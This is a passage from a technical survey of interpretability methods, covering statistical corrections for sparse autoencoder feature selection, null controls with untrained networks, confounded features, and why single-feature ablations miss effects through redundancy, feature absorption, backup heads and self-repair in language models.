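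Recording the maximum also saves a lot of computation. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value of about 0.000003 for each feature. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so testing the features one by one at that threshold would take more than 300,000 shuffles.

Such a strict cutoff misses real associations. A feature with a true correlation of 0.3 would pass the cutoff of 0.45 only about 4% of the time. Brain imaging has the same problem because a scan involves thousands of simultaneous tests. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Go Figure* that showing only the significant regions distorts the picture. In one of their examples, the usual image shows a single active region on the right side of the brain, but an image that also shows the weaker results, faintly, reveals activity on both sides.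 Similarly, the 20 features that pass a strict test may be a small fraction of the hundreds that the model uses to represent a concept.

Researchers who can tolerate a few errors often limit the false discovery rate instead, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of false discoveries}}{\text{number of discoveries}}\right].$$

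The standard way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $j$-th one with $jq/m$, where $q$ is the target rate. The researcher then keeps every feature up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. For example, suppose 164 of the 16,384 features have p-values below 0.001. Chance alone would produce about 16, so roughly a tenth of the 164 are false positives, and the procedure would keep all 164 at a target of 10%.

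In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) proposed this procedure for screening random directions in a network's activations. They note that the guarantee requires independent tests, so each direction would need its own set of random comparisons, which takes a lot of computation. The guarantee also holds for some kinds of positive dependence, but we can't assume that thousands of SAE features, some of which suppress others, meet those conditions.

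### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method that allows for dependence between features. Each feature gets a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without using the labels. A regression then predicts the label from both the real features and the knockoffs. Each feature's score $W_j$ is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.

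For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, the real version and the knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method keeps features with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

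Enkhbayar applied the method to a layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. With a target rate of 10%, it set a threshold of 0.158 and kept 129 of 512 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158, since 12 would have pushed the ratio just over 10%.

Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation out of the SAE's 32,768, so the study does not cover the other 98%, including rare but specific features. The error guarantee requires knockoffs that match the full distribution of the real activations. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which produces negative values and almost never an exact zero, whereas SAE activations are never negative and are often zero. The 10% limit is therefore approximate here, although the paper describes its guarantee as free of any assumption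 of normality. Knockoffs are also random, and the study used a single draw, so another draw might select a somewhat different set of features. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data.

Failing a strict test does not show that a feature carries no relevant signal, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% of the features carry none does not follow. The method should also give some negative scores to features that are merely irrelevant, yet the paper describes features with strongly negative scores as misleading.

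Knockoffs improve on simple correlation because the regression includes all 512 features, so a feature that predicts sentiment only through its overlap with another should get little credit. But the method cannot adjust for a cue that none of the 512 features captures, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that a selected feature may have no causal importance.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

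The best-known warning about uncorrected searches is a 2009 neuroscience experiment, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analyses of the time, they tested a great many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

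The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with all of its trained weights replaced by random ones. The experiment tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment across 300 sentences from film reviews. Several did at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper, that correction should remove them, so this part of the experiment closely matches the salmon result.

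A probe on the same untrained network also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, and correcting for multiple comparisons would not remove this result. An untrained network's activations still depend on which words are in the sentence, and a probe can learn that some words are more common in favourable reviews. The association is real and will replicate on new reviews. But the untrained network cannot judge reviews, so the probe's direction has no such behaviour to control.

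To separate what a network has learned from what is already in its input, the paper compares a trained model with many random versions of it. If $b$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

Sentiment probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model, though the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random networks only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' locations. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and probes on the final trained layers did clearly better than those on the random ones.

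A direction could fail this comparison and still control the output, because a trained model may well use information that its word vectors already contain. The comparison does, however, rule out treating a probe's success as evidence that the network learned to compute the concept.

### Confounds become more significant with more data

For a correlation $r$ across $n$ prompts, the test statistic is roughly $r\sqrt{n}$. A correlation of 0.1 gives a value of 1 with 100 prompts, which is not significant, and a value of 10 with 10,000 prompts, which is significant after any correction for 16,384 tests. If the correlation exists because the feature responds to a phrase that often accompanies the concept, more data will make the correlation more significant without reducing this omitted-variable problem. The hazard features that Basu and colleagues clamped without success were also statistically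 significant.

Researchers therefore have to look for each confound separately. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 16,384 features, with a target false discovery rate of only 0.1%. It still needs a separate rule to discard features that peak mostly at the ends of the protein segments, because these probably respond to how the researchers cut the segments from longer sequences.

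Earlier research on probes dealt with related problems. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained a probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. They subtracted its accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real task, and called the difference selectivity. Low selectivity is a sign that the probe is powerful enough to learn almost anything. Ravichander and colleagues addressed a different problem with the tense experiment, in which probes found a property that the models did not need for their task. Neither method tests whether a feature responds to the concept or to a cue that accompanies it.

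In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text to find SAE features that were more active on the reasoning. Candidates had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected significance test at the 1% level, show a minimum effect size, and separate the two kinds of text to a minimum degree, so the differences in activity are unlikely to be due to chance. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the team kept up to 100 features with the largest differences.

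For each feature, the team found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into web text, typically three in a passage of 64 tokens. In the 14 main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active. Across all 22 configurations, which include other models and ranking methods, the share ranged from 43% in the Gemma-2 models to 96%. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the average activation was 417 on ordinary web text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text. Inserting a few words thus produced about 94% of the difference that had made these features look like reasoning features.

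The headline range includes weak responses. If we count only large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the share in the main combinations is between 23% and 66%. The team also tried eight ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its strongest response, which is a small form of selection. But with 500 passages in each condition, chance would produce an effect large enough to count in fewer than 1% of features, even with eight attempts, so selection cannot explain the result.

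The team ran a second test on features that did not respond to inserted words. A language model proposed what each feature might be detecting, then wrote texts that should activate the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. All 248 features tested in the main combinations failed. One of them was active on sentences of the form "To do this effectively, I first...", even when they described stocking a break room, but not on a plainly worded solution to a subtraction problem. The test is demanding, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The result would be stronger evidence if a feature known to track reasoning had passed the test.

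Changing the reasoning dataset also changed most of the selection. Only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for mathematics problems and general questions. Chance would produce an overlap of less than one feature, so the selected features do have something in common across datasets, but the selection depends heavily on the topic and phrasing of the reasoning passages.

Ma and colleagues suggest why SAEs might favour cues. In their simplified model, the activation on reasoning text is $a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as the word "wait", and $g$ is the rest of the reasoning, spread over many other directions. An SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, there are 100 other directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.3, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.7. The other coefficients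 have a typical size of only 0.1 before the penalty, and the paper's theorem implies that less than 0.3% of their combined squared length survives. The model assumes a separate direction for each component, but a real SAE might learn a better set, so the model offers a possible cause of the bias without showing that the bias occurs in practice.

The team also steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three features, at twice the feature's highest activation. On a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On graduate-level science questions, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with them. None of the features improved accuracy, and two lowered it considerably. The team did not test random directions of the same size for comparison, so the drops could simply reflect the strength of the intervention.

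Other studies have used such features to make models reason longer. Ma and colleagues point out that a cue feature could do this by making the model write "wait", since the model usually checks its work after writing that word. A confounded feature can therefore be useful for steering even though it does not represent the concept in its label.

### How many selected features affect the output

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often features carefully selected by association matter to the model. The study trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using separate data for training the SAEs, interpreting their features and testing interventions. It labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. It kept only features whose token was more than four times as common as usual, a rule that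 rejected all 16 of the study's fake features, including random directions and scrambled copies.

The study then took the 150 most strongly associated features from each layer and removed them one at a time. A feature passed if removing it made the model significantly worse at predicting its token than at predicting other tokens. Of the 405 features with enough data and a suitable comparison, 45% passed. Only 0.5% of features with similar activity but different labels passed. Association was therefore a very useful guide, even though more than half of the tested features failed. The labels are next tokens, which are close to the model's output, so the success rate may be lower for concepts that describe the input.

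Some of the failures may come from the test itself. To check its sensitivity, the study removed directions identified by gradients as affecting the token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the selected features passed. In Pythia-410M, removing the gradient directions often had the wrong effect, so the failures there are harder to interpret. When the study activated features at positions where they are normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

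## Removing one feature when the model holds copies

More than half of the features in the Pythia experiment failed the removal test despite being strongly associated with their tokens, possibly because the model held the same information elsewhere. Ablating a feature tests whether the output depends on it. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing just one will not change it.

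### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw or without Billy's, so by a test that removes one cause at a time, neither rock broke it.

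In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) apply the same logic to a network in which components A and B feed a third component, which produces the output. In the table below, 1 means a component has its normal activation, and 0 means it has the activation from a corrupted prompt, such as a negative review in place of a positive one.

| A | B | Output if it needs A or B | Output if it needs A and B |
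|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the "or" network, removing one component from the normal run (the top row) doesn't change the output, but removing both breaks it. Restoring one component to the corrupted run (the bottom row) repairs the output completely. In the "and" network, removing either component breaks the output, and restoring only one has no effect. Removing B from the normal run and restoring A to the corrupted run both lead to the third row. Their results differ because they compare that row with different starting points.

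Real components are rarely all-or-nothing, but a response that levels off has a similar effect. Suppose two sentiment features each add 4 to a score $x$, and the probability of a favourable completion is $1/(1+e^{-(x-2)})$. The probability is 99.8% with both features, 88.1% with one and 11.9% with neither. Removing one feature lowers the probability by 11.7 percentage points, removing both lowers it by 87.8, and restoring one when both are missing raises it by 76.2. The attribution for removing one feature is even smaller, at 1 point, because the curve is almost flat at $x = 8$, where both features are present.

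In this example, the joint effect is almost four times the sum of the two single effects, which is a sign of redundancy. If the features contributed independently, the joint effect would equal the sum. The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced the activations of ten components behind a model's inflated confidence. Replacing all ten had a much larger effect than replacing any one, but less than the sum of the ten single effects. Components that work in a chain would produce this pattern, since breaking any one link causes most of the total effect.

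Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". The team searched for important connections between components by corrupting them in a normal run and by restoring them in a corrupted one. They classed connections found only by restoring as "or" connections, those found only by corrupting as "and" connections, and those found both ways as additive. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one "or" connection changed little, but removing two mattered. For "and" connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two.

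The weak effect of removing one "or" connection follows partly from the team's definition of these connections as ones that the first search missed. The effect of removing two is better evidence of copies. The "or" connections into a component also came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as expected of copies. Some of these components may be backup heads, which begin to contribute only after another head fails, so the experiment does not show that all the copies were active from the start.

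It is unclear how common full redundancy is. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each one can be detected. Chen and colleagues found that additive connections contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds, but their counts of each kind depended on the search method, so the counts don't settle the question. Partial redundancy, which shrinks the effect of a single ablation without hiding it, may well be more common.

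### How an SAE divides a concept

Ablating a single SAE feature can fail even if the model holds only one copy of a concept, because of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that responds to words starting with a capital "L". Removing the first would leave the model's information about "London" intact. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, no single feature in that SAE corresponds to what the model uses.

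Retraining an SAE from a different random start can change how it divides a concept into features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of removing a feature and removing its closest match in a second SAE for the same layer of an image model. The second SAE may spread the original feature over several of its own, so that removing any single one cannot reproduce the original effect. The paper therefore also builds replacements from weighted sums of features.

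Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature appears to track a concept but is inactive on some examples, because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe could detect its first letter. A second feature, which responds only to "short", was active instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's cosine similarity with the probe for the letter, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with s" to the residual stream.

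Ablation confirmed that the model depended on this second feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that removing it lowered the correct letter's score relative to the others by more than 6, while every other feature had an effect smaller than 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues first took out the part of its direction that lay along the probe, removing the rest had no significant effect. A researcher who chose the main feature for its correlation with the letter and ablated it on "short" would have found exactly zero effect, because the feature was already inactive.

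Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty used to train SAEs. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular directions of length one for "starts with s" and "short". The activation for "short" is $w_1 + w_2$, since the second concept never occurs without the first. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this activation with both features at an activity of 1, so its sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. If the second feature instead has the direction $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the SAE can switch the first feature off and reconstruct the activation just as well with a single activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Chanin and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four artificial concepts. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two concepts.

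The team found absorption in every SAE they tested. In the spelling task, average rates reached about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly. Rates were higher in larger and sparser SAEs. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure counts only cases where the main features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablations at the word have little effect.

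More recent evidence suggests that larger SAEs can avoid some of this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of up to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. A general feature for words starting with "a" deteriorated as the SAEs grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. It did not deteriorate when the team let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, so splitting may result largely from forcing too much sparsity. However, the study did not test interventions, and it counted directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. At that threshold, removing one direction could remove only 49% of the other's squared length.

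The SAE also misses part of the activation altogether. If $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction, the true activation is $h = \hat h + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. Removing feature $f$ and keeping the rest gives

$$h' = (\hat h - z_f d_f) + \varepsilon,$$

so anything that $\varepsilon$ contains about the concept stays in the stream. In the earlier example, suppose the SAE captures one of the two contributions to the score and the other lies in the remainder. Removing every sentiment feature in the SAE would then still leave the probability at 88.1%. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance leaves a remainder about a tenth as long as the typical deviation from the average activation, which could be enough to carry a concept. Researchers could discard the remainder, but this changes the model's behaviour before they remove anything. They would then have to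 compare the ablation with a run on the unedited reconstruction.

### Erasing every readable copy

One way around these problems is to remove a property wherever a classifier can find it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until the newest probe was at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Erasing information about where phrases start took 18 rounds, and erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, took 22. Removing only the first probe's directions would therefore have left both properties readable by another probe.

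The team applied the erasure after BERT's last layer, just before the model predicts each word. The words were visible to the model, which predicted about 94% of them correctly without any intervention. The table compares the damage from erasing each property with the damage from removing as many random directions, out of 768 dimensions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
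|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for parts of speech are convincing, because erasing this information damaged BERT's predictions far more than the random control did. Afterward, BERT sometimes replaced grammatical words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, since removing 738 of 768 dimensions ruins the predictions whichever directions one chooses. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can detect but that is not needed for prediction. A probe found phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, compared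 with 59.3% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not harm the predictions.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters, reporting a rank correlation of about 0.09 across the six properties. That result depends on how one measures the probe's success. Always guessing the most common label is right 86.1% of the time for named entities but only 11.4% of the time for grammatical relations. If we rank the properties by how far the probe exceeds guessing, the correlation with the damage from removing them is about 0.77, or about 0.5 after subtracting the damage caused by removing random directions. Six properties are too few to establish any of these correlations, but the experiment is weaker evidence against probes than the 0.09 figure suggests.

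The null result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last step. BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier, since word prediction got somewhat worse when the team masked the words and erased the boundaries from middle layers. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can read. After the team erased coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Information that a linear probe misses at one layer can become readable again at a later one.

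### Nine features together and eight features singly

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed groups of SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt gives the model arbitrary rules, such as that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find". The model must then spot such a pair in a list of unrelated words and give its label. The team selected features only by their activity, keeping those active on at least 90% of examples and consistently active across different sets of rules.

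In one SAE, nine features passed. The team tested only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing all nine features at the final position of the prompt cut it to 18.4%. Removing a random set of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over twenty such sets. In each case, the team added back the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct, so reconstruction errors cannot account for the drop.

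As a group, features chosen without any intervention were therefore very important to the task. The same was true to varying degrees in all twelve combinations of four tasks and three SAEs. The largest drop in accuracy was from 100% to 17.9%, on a task about made-up categories. The smallest was on a copying task, where accuracy fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% when random sets were removed. The choice of SAE mattered a lot even with the same model, layer and task. In another SAE, the same rule selected 25 features for the word-pair task, but removing all of them left accuracy at 76.5%. That SAE may have spread the relevant information over features that the rule missed, or left more of it in the remainder.

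The random sets are a good control, but removing them may not have moved the activations as far. Nine vectors of length one add up to a vector of length 3 if they are perpendicular and of length 9 if they are parallel, so features that point in similar directions make a larger joint edit. Hoang and colleagues also say that their results do not show that each selected feature is necessary. Without the single ablations, we cannot tell whether the nine features hold copies, work in a chain or include one that causes nearly all of the effect. Breaking a task is also not the same as controlling it, and the same study found that removing one feature often changes the output in different ways in different contexts.

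Removing features one at a time had far less effect in an image model. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft and an SAE on its last stage, which represents each image as a grid of 49 patches. Sharma chose eight features that appeared to correspond to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts of biplanes, and tested each feature on the 50 patches that activated it most. Setting the feature to zero at that patch lowered the score of the correct aircraft by 0.007 on average, and setting it to zero across the whole image lowered it by 0.098. Neither intervention changed any predictions. Blurring the patch and its neighbours in the image lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% of predictions when a random region of the same size was blurred.

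The features clearly pointed to regions that mattered, but the model need not have held a hidden copy of each feature. The simpler explanation is that many features each add a little evidence. Blurring a region disturbs all of them, and the prediction changes only when enough evidence has gone. An edit to one patch also loses most of its strength, because the classifier averages the 49 patches immediately after the point where Sharma intervened. Very little computation follows the averaging, so an "or" relationship between features is unlikely. The unexplained remainder is also a poor explanation, because Sharma discarded it and compared the results with an unedited reconstruction.

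The two studies don't isolate the benefit of removing features jointly, because they used different kinds of models, intervened at different depths and chose features by different rules. Sharma suggests removing groups of related aircraft features, which is the missing experiment.

### Interpreting a null result

If removing a feature changes nothing, and the test could have detected an effect, then the output does not need that feature on those prompts while everything else is intact. This is enough to tell a developer that switching off that feature alone will not stop the behaviour on those prompts. It does not show that the model does not use the concept, or that the feature is useless for steering. In the "or" network, activating either feature when both are off produces the full effect. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a feature where it is active and activating it where it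 is not. In the Pythia experiment, more features passed the activation test than the removal test, which is what redundancy would produce, although the two tests may also differ in strength.

A researcher can first check whether the feature was active on the prompts, since absorption may have kept it from activating. They can then remove the concept's whole direction from the activation instead of a single unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after finding that removing individual units changed a small language model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). It attributes the small effect to redundancy, because training had spread each feature over many units. Removing a direction also affects the SAE's remainder, but it misses copies that lie along other directions, so Elazar and colleagues had to repeat the procedure.

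Testing every combination of features is not feasible. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and even a group of 20 features has more than a million subsets. Removing a whole group at once takes little compute, but *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that this gives only a single number, which does not show which features carry the effect or how they depend on each other.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a small group of neurons in language models from three families, to see how much of the group is necessary and whether separate parts can each perform its function alone. It found that setting the neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions than replacing their activations with ones from other inputs. One kind of ablation may therefore show an effect where another shows none.

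## Backup heads and self-repair in later layers

Ablating a component can appear to have little effect because other active components carry copies of the same signal, or because components in later layers change their output to compensate. Researchers call the second effect self-repair and have measured it in many language models, but they disagree about its cause. Previously inactive components may take over the ablated component's function, or components that were already suppressing its signal may suppress less when that signal is removed.

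### The name movers in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small performs the task that Chen and colleagues later used. Each sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of a drink, and the model has to supply "Mary" as the recipient. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

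The team found 26 attention heads that do most of this task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others direct attention away from the repeated name. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" attend to the same name but lower its logit.

The team then removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The score fell by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the right name to the output, and the team called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". Four of these had closely resembled name movers before the removal. The other four had attended to both names equally or attended more to the wrong one.

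The backup heads are easy to miss in an intact model. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored within 0.10 of the full model, while the circuit that included them was 0.46 away. The smaller circuit's flaw appeared only when the team removed further groups of heads from both the circuit and the model. The model then performed much better than the circuit.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method therefore ablates each component twice, before and after removing the main ones, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. Suppose ablating a head doesn't change the score at first, but lowers it by 0.8 logits once the name movers are removed. The effect has grown by 0.8, so the head ranks highly. The method recovered the known backup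 heads in GPT-2 Small and was also applied to eight models from other families. But growth alone does not show that a head was dormant. A head that lowered the score by 0.5 before the removal and raised it by 0.3 afterward would also show a growth of 0.8.

### Measuring self-repair

Because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, we can calculate how much of a token's logit comes straight from one component, which is that component's direct effect. If the component writes $c$, the final matrix has the row $w$ for the token, and the model divides the stream by a scale factor $S$ before applying the matrix, then

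$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{w \cdot c}{S}.$$

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit after all later components have recomputed their outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the total change and the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

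Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

Measured self-repair is a net figure. Some later components may depend on the head's output and work worse without it, which lowers the measured self-repair and can make it negative. The measure is also uninformative about components that influence the output only through later layers, because they have almost no direct effect to restore.

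### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they computed the direct effect on the model's preferred next token, then measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

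In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, so ranking layers by total effect would give a very different order from ranking them by direct effect.

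Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made the direct effect of attention layer 20 grow. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less after an ablation. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

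After ablations in earlier layers, attention layers did much of the compensating, but at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLPs whose opposing effects weakened. The ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response at this layer, so the compensation was very predictable, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the lost effect was restored.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

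McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple circuits in which an ablation has no total effect. In the first, a later component always writes the opposite of what the first one writes. In the second, the later component is silent until the first one fails. With a first component that normally writes 0.5, the circuits behave like this:

| Circuit | State | First component | Later component | Output |
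|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | Intact | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Opposition | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | Intact | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backup | Ablated | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The later component's contribution rises by 0.5 in both circuits, so the self-repair formula gives 0.5 for both. Telling the circuits apart requires looking at what the later component writes in the intact model.

### Copy suppression

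Some of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small clearly comes from heads that oppose earlier components. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the negative name movers, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

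A head that suppresses copied words has little effect when nothing is copying them. Removing the three name movers therefore also weakens suppression by the two negative heads, which raises the score of the right name. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on the names task to these two heads. Other heads had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to raise the right name's score after the removal. The team found that these backup heads work by a different mechanism, so copy suppression does not fully explain the self-repair.

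A later study divides the compensation on the same task more completely. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, start from $D$, the direct contribution that disappears when they ablate the heads that retrieve the name. They then subtract everything that offsets it:

$$\text{harm} = D - R - B - N$$

Here $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling the residual stream at the end. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, or about a third, and other components accounted for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. Copy suppression's share is not far from the 39% in GPT-2 Small, although the two studies ablated different sets of heads and used different formulas.

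Self-repair on this task became much weaker as models grew. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after each lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, so its score ended slightly higher than before the damage. The 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. Copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model could recover more by reducing that suppression. The other attention heads also compensated for less of the remaining loss in the larger models.

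A null result in a small model is a poor predictor of the same ablation's effect in a large one. But size is probably not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model made up for about 70% of the loss when McGrath's team ablated whole layers on factual prompts.

### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside such narrow tasks. They ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the models. Many heads in the later layers showed partial self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

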